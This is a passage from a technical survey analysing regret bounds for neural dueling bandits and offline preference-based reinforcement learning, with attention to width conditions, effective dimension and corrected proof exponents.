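With $N=5$, $\kappa=0.105$, $\lambda_0=0.01$ and $\lambda=1$, the right-hand side is about $0.021\,T$. It passes $\sqrt T$ after about 2,300 rounds, when both are 48. Theorem 2, the regret bound for NDB-UCB, stops being useful much earlier because of its constants. At 2,300 rounds it allows a regret of at least 46,000, while the trivial bound is 4,600. For the theorem to hold with 95% probability, the term $2\log(1/\delta)$ in the confidence multiplier keeps the bound above $7T$ for every $T$, so at these values the theorem never improves on the trivial bound.

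At 10,000 rounds, with the other values unchanged, Theorem 2 can beat the trivial bound only if $\lambda_0$ is below about 0.0005, and this limit falls as $1/\sqrt T$ in longer runs. But a smaller $\lambda_0$ makes the width condition harder to meet. Zhou and colleagues' lemma representing the reward as a linear function of the gradients requires a width proportional to $1/\lambda_0^4$, so lowering $\lambda_0$ from 0.01 to 0.0005 multiplies the required width by 160,000.

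### Which inputs escape the problem

One reply to these arguments is that the floor need not be constant. For inputs with a fixed number of coordinates, it cannot be, because some inputs end up close together as more are added to the sphere. In the normalization that Vakili and colleagues use, the closed formula for a two-layer ReLU network gives a kernel value of 2 between an input and itself and about $2-\theta/\pi$ between two inputs a small angle $\theta$ apart. A kernel matrix that contains both inputs has an eigenvalue of at most about $\theta/\pi$, so two answers one degree apart bring the floor below 0.006.

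For ReLU networks and evenly spread inputs, the eigenvalue rates suggest that the floor, the smallest of $T$ eigenvalues, falls as $T\cdot T^{-d/(d-1)}=T^{-1/(d-1)}$. For $d=5$ that is $T^{-1/4}$, and the floor argument then gives a log-determinant of at least order $T^{3/4}$. This is slower than linear growth, but at constant $\lambda$ the NeuralUCB bound still exceeds $T$. In high dimensions the floor may hardly shrink, because random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another and would stay so over any realistic number of rounds.

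A second reply is that real inputs lie near a low-dimensional subspace. The tangent kernel depends only on the inner products of unit-length inputs, so inputs that lie exactly in a $k$-dimensional subspace behave like inputs with $k$ coordinates. With $k=2$, the SupNeuralUCB form is much smaller, at $T^{0.75}$, or 1,000 at 10,000 rounds, but the NeuralUCB form with constant $\lambda$ is still of order $T$. Keeping the effective dimension low would require low-dimensional gradient features, not just low-dimensional inputs, and a ReLU kernel has infinitely many feature directions even when the input has two coordinates.

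The log-determinant can be large even when the answers lie only close to a simple set. Suppose 50,000 answers form a few tight clusters, and any two answers in a cluster are one degree apart. Each answer adds about 0.006 to the log-determinant when $\lambda=1$, for a total of about 290, and $290\sqrt T$ is 29,000 at 10,000 rounds. The ReLU kernel is unusually sensitive to small differences because its value falls in proportion to the angle, whereas the value of a smooth kernel, such as the Gaussian, falls in proportion to the square of the angle.

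Fast eigenvalue decay is a third possibility. Zhou and colleagues note that the effective dimension grows only logarithmically with $T$ in several special cases. Logarithmic growth requires eigenvalues that decay faster than polynomially, such as exponentially, or inputs that repeat. Deb and colleagues attribute it to polynomial decay, but the ReLU eigenvalues decay polynomially and the information gain still grows as $T^{(d-1)/d}$.

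Exact repetition is the most favourable case, but even there the constants keep the bound uninformative for many rounds. In the earlier example, the same five options with perpendicular gradients appear in every round. If they have the rewards of answers A to E, counting each option once gives $S\approx2.3$, and the pairwise dimension grows only logarithmically, to about 52 after 750,000 rounds. With $\lambda=1$ and 95% probability, the bound in Theorem 2 first falls below the trivial bound at around 750,000 rounds, far more than a learner would need to rank five answers.

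How tightly the answers cluster in a real preference dataset has to be measured. Vakili and colleagues observe that the neural bandit papers did not characterize the information gain and left their regret bounds implicit. In their own experiments, prediction error on artificial rewards with up to four input coordinates falls at rates consistent with the theory, but these experiments do not measure the effective dimension of text embeddings. Computing it for a sample of 10,000 embedded answers would be practical, since the kernel matrix takes up less than a gigabyte. Theorem 2 is informative at 10,000 rounds with $\kappa=0.105$ and $\lambda=1$ only if the pairwise dimension is below about 7. With five options per round and contrasts whose squared length averages 1, a single direction of variation already contributes about 9.

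### Algorithms without an effective dimension

Deb and colleagues avoid the effective dimension by dropping confidence widths. Their algorithm NeuSquareCB predicts a loss for each option, where a lower loss means a better option, and then chooses at random. If option $b$ has the lowest predicted loss, every other option $x$ gets the probability

$$\frac{1}{N+c\,(\hat y_x-\hat y_b)},$$

and $b$ gets the rest. The constant $c$ controls how strongly the learner favours the option that looks best. Suppose the predicted losses of answers A to E are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and $c=20$. The learner shows A with probability 0.72, B with 0.11, C with 0.08, D with 0.05 and E with 0.04.

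A theorem by Foster and Rakhlin bounds the regret of this rule by a multiple of $\sqrt{NT\,R_{\text{sq}}}$, where $R_{\text{sq}}$ is how much the network's total squared prediction error exceeds that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. The standard analysis of wide networks gives $R_{\text{sq}}$ of order $\sqrt T$ and hence regret of order $\sqrt N\,T^{3/4}$. Deb and colleagues aim to lower $R_{\text{sq}}$ to order $\log T$ by adding a small random perturbation to the network's output, which would make the regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$ up to logarithms. A second algorithm, NeuFastCB, uses a logarithmic loss and has a bound of order $\sqrt{L^*N}+N$, where $L^*$ is the total loss of the best policy. The bound is therefore tighter when the best options have losses near zero.

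The logarithmic rate can't hold if the outcomes are noisy. In the proof, the best weights in hindsight fit every observed outcome, including the noise, so the learner's total squared error is also of order $\log T$. But the learner predicts each outcome before seeing it, so if outcomes have variance $v$, its expected squared error is at least $v$ per round. A duel between two equally good answers has $v=1/4$, so the expected total over 10,000 such duels is at least 2,500, whereas $\log 10{,}000$ is about 9. The argument is more plausible for deterministic rewards. The theorem for the logarithmic loss also requires outcomes strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes wins and losses recorded as 1 and 0.

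The analysis of these algorithms also assumes that the tangent kernel matrix at the starting weights is invertible, with its smallest eigenvalue at least $\lambda_0 > 0$, and it requires a network width of order $T^5/\lambda_0^6$. A small $\lambda_0$ no longer conflicts with the regret rate, but it still requires a wider network.

Deb and colleagues compared their algorithms with NeuralUCB, Neural Thompson Sampling and others on six classification datasets, where the reward is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Every 500 rounds they sampled more examples from the class on which the algorithm had been least accurate. NeuFastCB had the lowest regret on all six. They ran their algorithms without the output perturbation that the theorems rely on and used diagonal approximations for NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling, so the results don't test the regret bounds for their algorithms or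 for those two.

EE-Net, which Ban and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains one network to predict rewards and another to predict how much the learner would gain by exploring. Its regret bound is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms and does not depend on the effective dimension. Deb and colleagues point out that the proof assumes the options in each round come independently from one fixed distribution, and that the algorithm must store every past version of the network and pick one at random. Prompts sampled from a fixed list could satisfy the proof's assumption, but candidate answers would not if developers keep updating the language model that writes them, because each update changes their distribution.

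## How wide the network must be and how far its weights may move

The regret theorems for NeuralUCB and NDB-UCB treat a trained network as a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at initialization. This approximation is accurate only if training leaves the weights close to their starting values, and the proofs rely on a very wide network to keep the approximation error small. For NDB-UCB, the width condition is of order $T^{14}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With 2,000 rounds, that is about $1.6\times10^{46}$ units per layer. The published exponents contain an error, but the corrected condition, of order $T^{10}$, still requires about $10^{33}$ units per layer.

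### How far training can move the weights

Before training, the network predicts a reward of zero for every option, so it gives each outcome of a duel a probability of one half. Each past duel then contributes $\log 2\approx0.69$ to the cross-entropy sum, and the penalty for moving the weights is zero. If training does not raise the total loss, the penalty at the end cannot exceed the loss at the start:

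$$\frac\lambda2\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|^2\le\frac{t\log2}{m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le1.18\sqrt{\frac{t}{m\lambda}} .$$

Verma and colleagues round the constant up to 2, which gives the same radius as in NeuralUCB. The argument holds at any width. The ball around the starting weights shrinks as the network widens or the penalty increases, and grows with each duel.

Consider a network with two hidden layers and ten inputs, initialized as in NeuralUCB, with $\lambda=1$ and 2,000 past duels.

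| Width | Length of the starting weight vector | Largest movement the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 7.4 |
| 4,096 | 91 | 0.82 |

The weights could move by two thirds of their original length at width 50, but by less than 1% at width 4,096, a common hidden size in medium-sized language models.

Even a small relative movement of the weights can change the predictions a lot. The length of the network's gradient grows as $\sqrt m$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt m$ in the radius. Up to a constant, the output can therefore change by $1.18\sqrt{tL/\lambda}$, or about 91 in this example, at any width. Extra width instead limits how much the gradient changes as the weights move.

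### From the radius to the linearization error

A ReLU network is linear in the weights of any one layer until a unit switches on or off. The linearization error therefore depends on how many units can switch when the weights move a distance $\tau$, and a rough calculation gives the exponent.

In a hidden layer, the input to a typical unit has size about $1/\sqrt m$. About a fraction $p$ of the units have inputs smaller than $p/\sqrt m$, and these units need the smallest weight changes to switch. Switching one of them takes a weight change of squared length about $p^2/m$, so switching all $pm$ of them takes a total of about $p^3$, which cannot exceed $\tau^2$. At most a fraction $p\approx\tau^{2/3}$ of the units can therefore switch.

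Each switched unit changes its own part of the gradient, so the relative change in the gradient's length is about $\sqrt p=\tau^{1/3}$. The gradient has length of order $\sqrt m$, and the weights travel a distance $\tau$. Multiplying the three factors gives a linearization error of order

$$\tau^{1/3}\cdot\sqrt m\cdot\tau=\tau^{4/3}\sqrt m .$$

Zhou and colleagues take the rigorous versions of these bounds from Allen-Zhu and colleagues and from Cao and Gu. They add powers of the depth $L$ and a factor of $\sqrt{\log m}$. Substituting a radius proportional to $\sqrt{t/(m\lambda)}$ then gives

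$$\text{linearization error}\;\le\; C\,m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log m}\;L^3\Big(\frac t\lambda\Big)^{2/3}.$$

The bound on the fraction of units that switch falls slowly with width because it covers the worst direction of movement, which switches the units closest to their thresholds. By a rough calculation, most of the units could switch at width 4,096 with 2,000 duels. Keeping the bound below 1% would take about 3 billion units per layer.

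The rigorous bounds also apply only inside a small ball, whose radius is at most a constant times $L^{-6}(\log m)^{-3/2}$. If that constant is 1, a network with three layers of weights needs a width of about $1.5\times10^{14}$ for the published radius for 2,000 duels to fit inside the ball. The lemmas may therefore not apply at practical widths, but that would not mean that the linear approximation is bad.

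(These bounds are for a network whose output includes NeuralUCB's factor of $\sqrt m$. Verma and colleagues omit the factor from their definition of the network but use gradient bounds that depend on it.)

### The published exponents for duels

The version of the neural dueling bandits paper available in April 2025 has an exponent on $t/\lambda$ of $4/3$ in the linearization error and $1/3$ in the bound on the change in the gradient. The substitution gives $2/3$ and $1/6$. The published exponents are twice these values, as if the radius were proportional to $t/\lambda$ instead of $\sqrt{t/\lambda}$. The appendix of Zhou and colleagues uses the same radius and lemmas and has $t^{2/3}$ and $t^{1/6}$, which supports the correction.

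The proof for duels has four conditions on the network's width. The corrected powers below are not in the paper. They come from repeating the proof's steps with the smaller exponents.

| Purpose of the condition | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Make the true rewards linear in the starting gradients | $T^4$ | $T^4$ |
| Limit the effect of gradient change on the confidence width | $T^8$ | $T^7$ |
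| Limit the effect of linearization error on the confidence width | $T^{14}$ | $T^{10}$ |
| Limit the linearization error's total contribution to regret | $T^{14}$ | $T^{10}$ |

The last row is the easiest to check. The regret proof adds six times the linearization error in each of $T$ rounds, and the theorem allows these additions to total at most 1. The error in each round must therefore be at most $1/(6T)$:

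$$6T\cdot C\,m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log m}\,L^3\Big(\frac T\lambda\Big)^{2/3}\le1
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
\frac{m}{(\log m)^3}\ge(6C)^6L^{18}\,\frac{T^{10}}{\lambda^4} .$$

The large power comes from the factor $m^{-1/6}$, because solving for $m$ raises everything else to the sixth power. With the published exponent of $4/3$, the same calculation gives $T^{14}/\lambda^8$.

The two middle rows concern the condition that the loss has zero gradient at the trained weights. The proof needs this condition for the linear model, but training establishes it for the real network. Replacing the trained gradients with the starting ones adds an error of order $m^{-1/6}t^{1/6}$ for each past duel, which sums to $m^{-1/6}T^{7/6}$ over all duels. Replacing the network's predictions with linear ones adds an error of order $m^{-1/6}t^{2/3}$ per duel, which sums to $m^{-1/6}T^{5/3}$. Keeping these totals below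 a constant requires widths of order $T^7$ for the first and $T^{10}$ for the second.

The correction lowers the width condition without changing the regret bound. Raising the penalty $\lambda$ with $T$, as the previous section suggested, would lower the condition further by shrinking the ball. For a ReLU network with five input coordinates, $\lambda$ would be about $T^{0.44}$, and the largest power of $T$ in the corrected condition would fall from $T^{10}$ to about $T^{8.2}$.

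### The error at practical widths

Even with the corrected exponent, the guarantee gives no useful bound for a network of ordinary size. The table gives the linearization error for $T=2{,}000$, $\lambda=1$ and three layers of weights, with the unknown constant $C$ set to 1.

| Width | Published exponent, $4/3$ | Corrected exponent, $2/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 700,000 | 4,400 |
| 4,096 | 490,000 | 3,100 |

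The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, so two rewards can differ by at most 2. Its bound on the error of a predicted difference contains twice the quantity in the table. At width 4,096, the bound can be informative only if $C$ is below about 0.0003, and the lemmas do not give the value of $C$.

Increasing the width $m$ from 50 to 4,096 lowers the bound by only 30%. The factor $m^{-1/6}$ falls from 0.52 to 0.25, but $\sqrt{\log m}$ rises from 2.0 to 2.9, which offsets much of the gain.

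### Comparing the algorithms

Oh and colleagues compare the width conditions of several neural bandit algorithms. The last column below shows for how many rounds a network of width 4,096 would meet each condition if only the power of $T$ mattered.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Width condition | Width for 2,000 rounds | Rounds covered at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-LinUCB | Numerical | $T^3$ | $8\times10^9$ | 16 |
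| NVLDB | Duels | $T^6$ | $6.4\times10^{19}$ | 4 |
| NeuralUCB | Numerical | $T^7$ | $1.3\times10^{23}$ | 3 |
| NDB-UCB and NDB-TS, corrected | Duels | $T^{10}$ | $1.0\times10^{33}$ | 2 |
| NDB-UCB and NDB-TS, published | Duels | $T^{14}$ | $1.6\times10^{46}$ | 1 |

The omitted factors usually make the requirement larger. For three layers of weights, the $L^{18}$ in the NDB condition is about 390 million, and at these widths $(\log m)^3$ is in the hundreds of thousands or more.

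The $T^7$ figure for NeuralUCB understates the width its regret theorem needs. In the proof, $T^7$ is the width at which the difference between the trained weights and those of a linearized network fits inside the radius. The theorem requires a width polynomial in $T$ but does not specify the power.

The full regret proof requires the width to grow as a much larger power of $T$. Zhou and colleagues include a correction for finite width in the confidence multiplier $\gamma_T$. As published, this correction is of order $m^{-1/6}T^{19/6}$, so it stays bounded only if the width $m$ is at least of order $T^{19}$. Two steps in its derivation each add an unnecessary factor of $\sqrt T$. One substitutes the radius incorrectly, and the other uses the norm of the gradient matrix where its square root would do. Removing both factors lowers the requirement to $T^{13}$, which is still above the corrected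 condition for duels.

The linearization error in NeuralUCB's regret is a smaller obstacle. The main text gives a total error of $m^{-1/6}T^{8/3}$, but the appendix proves an error of order $m^{-1/6}t^{2/3}$ per round, which adds up to $m^{-1/6}T^{5/3}$. Keeping this total bounded requires a width $m$ of order $T^{10}$, the same power as for duels. The proof for duels avoids NeuralUCB's larger correction by assuming that training reaches an exact minimum of the loss. So the gap between $T^7$ and $T^{14}$ does not measure how much harder it is to learn from comparisons.

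### How a tighter radius lowers the width

Two choices explain most of the variation in the table. One is whether the bound on weight movement grows over time, and the other is how much total error the proof allows. Write the radius as $R/\sqrt m$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the linearization error over all rounds is then $T\,m^{-1/6}R^{4/3}$, which leads to these widths:

| Bound on weight movement | Total error at most 1 | Total error at most $\sqrt T$ |
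|---|---|---|
| $R$ grows as $\sqrt T$ | $T^{10}$ | $T^7$ |
| $R$ stays constant | $T^6$ | $T^3$ |

A total error of $\sqrt T$ would not change the order of the regret bound, so requiring a total of at most 1 is stricter than necessary. A constant $R$ lowers the exponent of $T$ by four in either column. The bottom row matches the conditions for NVLDB and Neural-LinUCB, although their proofs are for algorithms that explore using only the network's last layer.

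Neural-LinUCB gets its constant bound from the least-squares formula for the output weights. Duels have no such formula, and Oh and colleagues attribute the $T^{14}$ condition of earlier work to its absence. However, correcting the exponents reduces the gap between that condition and their own $T^6$ from eight powers of $T$ to four, so the missing formula can account for at most half of the original gap.

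Oh and colleagues bound the output weights without the formula by combining their bootstrap argument, which repeatedly tightens a rough bound, with spectral analysis, which uses a matrix's eigenvalues to limit how far it can stretch a vector.

We can sketch the same idea for the full-gradient proof of NDB-UCB, though this sketch is not a published theorem. Suppose that the network has width $T^6$ and that the reward's norm and the pairwise effective dimension do not grow with $T$.

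1. The loss argument gives the rough bound $R\approx\sqrt T$.
2. With this $R$, the change in the gradients adds an error of order $R^{1/3}$ to the confidence bound, and the linearization error adds one of order $R^{4/3}/\sqrt T$. Both are of order $T^{1/6}$.
3. The confidence bound limits the distance between the trained weights and $\theta^*$, which is itself close to $\theta_0$. The new bound on $R$ is therefore a constant plus a term of order $T^{1/6}$.
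4. Repeating the argument reduces that term to order $T^{1/18}$, and further repetitions bring $R$ down to a constant.

For 2,000 rounds and without constants, the growing term falls from 45 to 3.5 and then to 1.5. The second step needs a sharper inequality than the one Verma and colleagues use. They add up the lengths of the errors from all past duels, which gives a factor of $t$. For errors $a_s$ multiplying the contrasts $z_s$, the matrix $V_t$ already contains those contrasts, so

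$$\Big\|\sum_{s<t}a_sz_s\Big\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le\sqrt{\sum_{s<t}a_s^2} ,$$

which grows only as $\sqrt t$ when the individual errors have a fixed bound.

### Sufficient conditions and necessary ones

All these width conditions are sufficient, but a narrower network may still behave almost linearly. Zhou and colleagues call their width bound "likely not tight" and use much narrower networks in their experiments. The lemmas cover every weight vector in the ball, including those that switch as many units on or off as possible, while gradient descent reaches only a few of these vectors and nothing directs it toward the worst ones.

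The proof that the true rewards are linear in the network's gradients at initialization requires every entry of the finite network's kernel matrix to be within $\lambda_0/(2TN)$ of its infinite-width limit, where $T$ is the number of rounds, $N$ is the number of options per round and $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix. The lemma used to guarantee this requires a width proportional to the inverse fourth power of that tolerance. With 2,000 rounds, five options and $\lambda_0=0.01$, the tolerance is $5\times10^{-7}$ and the width is about $1.6\times10^{25}$, before including constants and powers of the depth.

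By comparison, fitting arbitrary rewards on 10,000 distinct inputs requires at least 10,000 distinct gradient features. A network with two hidden layers and ten inputs has that many at a width of about 200, even after allowing for the duplicated halves. Having enough features does not guarantee that they are independent or that the fitted weights are small, so 200 is only a lower limit. The true requirement lies between 200 and $10^{25}$, and the proof does not narrow that range. A proof could also avoid the condition by assuming that the reward is linear in the finite network's gradients.

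Smooth activations allow a sharper analysis because no unit switches abruptly. A second-order expansion, like the one behind the laziness condition of Chizat and colleagues, gives a linearization error of order $R^2/\sqrt m$ and a relative gradient change of order $R/\sqrt m$. With these rates, the bootstrap sketch needs a width of order $T^2$ instead of $T^6$, or 4 million units for 2,000 rounds. This estimate covers only the errors caused by weight movement, and its constants could grow quickly with depth. Smoother activations also restrict the set of rewards with bounded norm, as the previous section explained.

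Avoiding confidence widths does not remove the need for a very wide network either. The condition of Deb and colleagues, $T^5/\lambda_0^6$, gives about $3\times10^{28}$ units for $T=2{,}000$ rounds and $\lambda_0=0.01$.

No network of practical width satisfies any of these published conditions. The kernel measurements by Lee and colleagues suggest that the theory is pessimistic, but they come from an easy task with few examples, whereas the bandit proofs need the linear approximation to hold after thousands of noisy comparisons. Showing that a network of ordinary width stays close to the linear model therefore requires measuring the trained network.

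## Preferences over whole trajectories and from fixed datasets

The bandit proofs treat each duel as a choice between two single options. But when people judge a robot's attempts at a task or an assistant's handling of a long conversation, they compare whole sequences of actions. Developers also often train on comparisons collected earlier, so the learner cannot choose which options people compare. No published theorem appears to cover trained networks, whole-sequence comparisons and fixed datasets together. The steps below that combine published results are derivations and are marked as such.

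The usual model for sequences is a Markov decision process. An episode has $H$ steps (distinct from the kernel matrix $\mathbf H$). At each step the learner sees a state and takes an action, and the transition probabilities determine the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory $\tau$ is the resulting list of state-action pairs $x_1,\dots,x_H$. Its return is the total reward $f(x_1)+\dots+f(x_H)$. A person compares two trajectories, and the Bradley-Terry-Luce model applies to the difference between their returns.

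### Summing gradients over a trajectory

The derivation here extends the confidence theorem of Verma and colleagues and is not in their paper. If one network predicts the reward of every step, the predicted return is a sum, and so is its gradient:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^H g(x_h;\theta_0),\qquad z(\tau,\tau')=\frac{G(\tau)-G(\tau')}{\sqrt m}.$$

The kernel value between two trajectories is the sum of the $H^2$ kernel values between their steps. The ellipsoid argument for duels still works when the contrast is between trajectories, but its constants are worse.

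The bound on weight movement does not depend on $H$, since the loss before training is the same for trajectories of any length. The linearization error can grow by a factor of $H$, because the errors of $H$ predictions can add up. The required width therefore grows as $H^6$, so $H=10$ requires a network a million times wider than $H=1$. The cruder inequality in the published proof gives $H^{12}$, because the contrasts can also be $H$ times as long.

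If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the returns of two trajectories of length $H$ can differ by up to $H$, and the link-curvature constant $\kappa$ can fall to about $e^{-H}$. Raising $H$ from 1 to 10 then increases $1/\kappa$ from 5.1 to 22,000. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as $1/\kappa^2$, so it increases by a factor of 19 million. With rewards between −1 and 1, the range that Verma and colleagues allow, $1/\kappa$ would be 485 million at $H=10$.

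This exponential growth comes from summing rewards, not from length itself. A reward model that gives a complete answer one bounded score treats the answer as a single option. The bandit theorem then applies without the factor $H$, but the options are all the answers the language model could write.

The method that Ben Yahmed and colleagues use to remove $1/\kappa$ from the leading term does not carry over directly to preferences over whole trajectories, because it assumes that a lopsided duel implies large regret. With random transitions, two runs of the best policy can have returns of 10 and 0 by luck, so the duel is lopsided even though the learner has no regret.

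### Trajectories the learner could reach

In a bandit, the contexts don't depend on the learner's actions, so the effective dimension can be defined on a fixed list of inputs. In a sequential problem, each action affects later states, and the bound has to hold for every trajectory that some policy could produce. With five actions, ten steps and a different state after every sequence of actions, there are about 9.8 million trajectories and 12.2 million state-action pairs.

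*Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) keeps the effective dimension independent of the number of rounds by fixing the set of options. A similar bound for these trajectories could be in the millions. The information gain is more useful here. Each contrast adds or subtracts $2H$ step features $\phi_j$, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

$$zz^\top\preceq 2H\sum_{j=1}^{2H}\phi_j\phi_j^\top .$$

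The log-determinant for $T$ trajectory duels is therefore at most that of $2HT$ single steps with the kernel multiplied by $2H$. For a ReLU network with five input coordinates and a fixed ratio $\lambda/\kappa$, the log-determinant still grows as $T^{0.8}$, with a constant up to 120 times larger when $H=10$.

The lemma that expresses the rewards as exactly linear in the gradients is harder to extend. The network width it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of inputs, so going from 10,000 inputs to 12.2 million multiplies the width by about $2\times10^{12}$. With continuous states, there is no finite list of inputs, so the proof has to assume that the reward has a bounded norm under the kernel.

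*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) makes this assumption for both the reward and the transitions. Its algorithm, PROSTO, learns online from one comparison per episode with a fixed kernel. PROSTO can't use the ordinary exploration bonus, which depends on the summed features of a trajectory, because the trajectory is not yet determined when the learner chooses a policy. Instead, it adds a random function to the estimated reward. This function is drawn from a Gaussian process that varies most in poorly explored directions. The function's values add up along a trajectory, so the learner can plan one step at a time, and the variance of their sum matches the trajectory's squared confidence width.

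If the kernel's eigenvalues fall as $i^{-b}$ with $b>1$, the regret over $T$ episodes is, for large $T$ and up to logarithms, of order

$$\frac{H^{5/2}}{\kappa}\,T^{\,1-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}} .$$

The ReLU tangent kernel with five input coordinates has $b=1.25$, which gives an exponent of 0.989. With $H=10$ and ignoring other constants, the bound would improve on the trivial bound $HT$ only after about $10^{526}$ episodes. Even this relies on the theorem's assumption that the kernel's eigenfunctions share a common bound. *UBP2* (2026) combines Gaussian-process models of reward and transitions in a planning algorithm, and its regret bound is sublinear for linear and Gaussian kernels. Neither result covers a network trained by gradient descent.

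### Pessimism when the data are fixed

With a fixed dataset, an exploration bonus is harmful because it directs the learner towards actions that the data barely cover, and no new feedback will correct a mistake. Pessimistic methods subtract the confidence width instead. Suppose the predicted advantages of two policies over a baseline are 0.9 and 0.7, with widths of 0.6 and 0.1. An optimistic method chooses the first policy because its upper bound is 1.5, compared with 0.8 for the second. A pessimistic method compares the lower bounds, which are 0.3 and 0.6, and chooses the second policy.

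Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$, let $L(\pi)$ be a lower bound on it, and let $\hat\pi$ maximize $L$. For any target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-L(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-L(\pi_{\text{tar}}),$$

and if $L$ is the estimate minus its width, the last difference is at most twice the target's width. The data only need to be informative about the target. Without the penalty, the gap also depends on the reward error under the learned policy, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows by splitting it into two terms. That second error is dangerous because the learner picked the policy for its high predicted reward.

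### Penalties from network gradients

Nguyen-Tang and coauthors brought pessimism to wide networks for numerical rewards. NeuraLCB, which Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits*, is NeuralUCB with the sign of the bonus reversed. It passes through $n$ recorded choices once, taking one gradient step for each. Its coverage constant $C$ is an upper limit on

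$$\frac{\text{probability that the best policy picks an option}}{\text{probability that the recorded policy picked it}} .$$

If the logs contain the best option at least 20% of the time in every context, $C=5$ suffices, however rarely they contain the others. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues state an expected loss of order $C\sqrt{\tilde d/n}$, where $\tilde d$ is the effective dimension, which improves on NeuralUCB's rate by a factor of $\sqrt{\tilde d}$.

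The theorem cannot be right as printed. Its multiplier on the gradient width is proportional to $m^{-1/2}$, so the penalty vanishes as the network widens, and the learner picks the option with the highest prediction. Suppose the logs contain only the best option for each of two users, and these options have perpendicular inputs and a reward of 0.7 each. An untried option, available to both users, has an input halfway between these two and a true reward of 0. The tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network predicts about 0.79 for the untried option, so the learner keeps choosing it although $C=1$. Restoring the missing factor of $\sqrt m$ makes the multiplier grow in proportion to $n$, which makes the guarantee worse than the trivial one.

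*VIPeR* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2023) uses a multiplier that doesn't vanish and covers sequences of decisions. Its algorithm works backwards from the last step, and at each step the regression target is the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It trains several networks on copies of the data with different Gaussian noise added to the targets, then uses the lowest prediction for each action. This makes the estimates pessimistic without inverting the gradient matrix.

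The loss is bounded by a multiple of the total gradient width that the best policy would meet along its trajectory. If $C$ limits how much more often the best policy visits any state-action pair than the recorded policy did, then for $n$ trajectories the bound is of order

$$\frac{C\,H^{5/2}\,\tilde d}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $H=10$, $C=5$ and $\tilde d=10$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the largest possible loss after about 2.5 million trajectories. In the worst case the bound does not shrink, because the effective dimension grows faster than $\sqrt n$. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give a rate of $n^{0.6}$ for five input coordinates, and the eigenvalue rates of Vakili and colleagues imply $n^{0.8}$.

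The proof assumes completeness, meaning that for any bounded guess at the next state's value, the reward plus the expected next value must belong to a class of infinitely wide networks with bounded weights. This constrains the transitions as well as the reward.

The experiments support pessimism more than they support the tangent kernel. On classification data turned into bandit problems, NeuraLCB did much better than an identically trained network without the penalty. Linear models on the gradient features at initialization barely worked on any dataset, although in theory the trained network should stay close to such a model. These runs used a diagonal approximation of the gradient matrix. Nguyen-Tang and Arora found that the full matrix did not always perform better than its diagonal with networks of width 64, and they question how useful tangent-kernel uncertainty is in practice.

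### Coverage when people compare trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supply the preference part. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, fits a reward to the recorded comparisons by maximum likelihood and keeps the set $\mathcal R$ of all candidate rewards that fit almost as well. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

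$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

The subtracted term, the average reward of trajectories from a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, is needed because comparisons reveal only reward differences. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of one side of the recorded pairs. If a policy can reproduce that distribution, it scores zero under every candidate reward function. The chosen policy is then at least as good as the recorded behaviour whenever $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward function.

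For a candidate reward $r$, let $\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')$ be the true return difference minus the difference that $r$ predicts. If the recorded pairs come from $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the coverage coefficient is

$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_r\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{tar}},\,\tau'\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_0,\,\tau'\sim\mu_1}[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')^2]}}\right\}.$$

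It is large if some candidate fits the recorded pairs well but misjudges the target. With $\mathcal N$ for the number of functions needed to approximate the class, the guarantee for known transitions is, up to a constant,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \frac{C_r}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}} .$$

For an unrestricted class of rewards, $C_r^2$ can be as large as the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability under the policy that generated the data. Suppose the data policy takes the target's action half the time at each of ten steps, independently. The ratio is then 2 for each action but $2^{10}=1{,}024$ for the whole trajectory.

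Zhan and colleagues prove that covering single steps is not enough in general, even if rewards add up over steps. A small example (not theirs) shows why. An episode has two steps, each with actions L and R. The data contain only the trajectories LL and RR, in equal numbers, so each action appears half the time at each step. Suppose R earns 1 at the first step, L earns 1 at the second, and the other choices earn 0. Both recorded trajectories return 1, so either is equally likely to be preferred in a comparison, and RL is best with a return of 2. Exchanging the two actions' rewards at each step leaves the data unchanged but makes LR best, so the best policy cannot be identified from any number of these comparisons.

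*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a more favourable bound for rewards that add up over steps. It limits the error in a policy's relative return by

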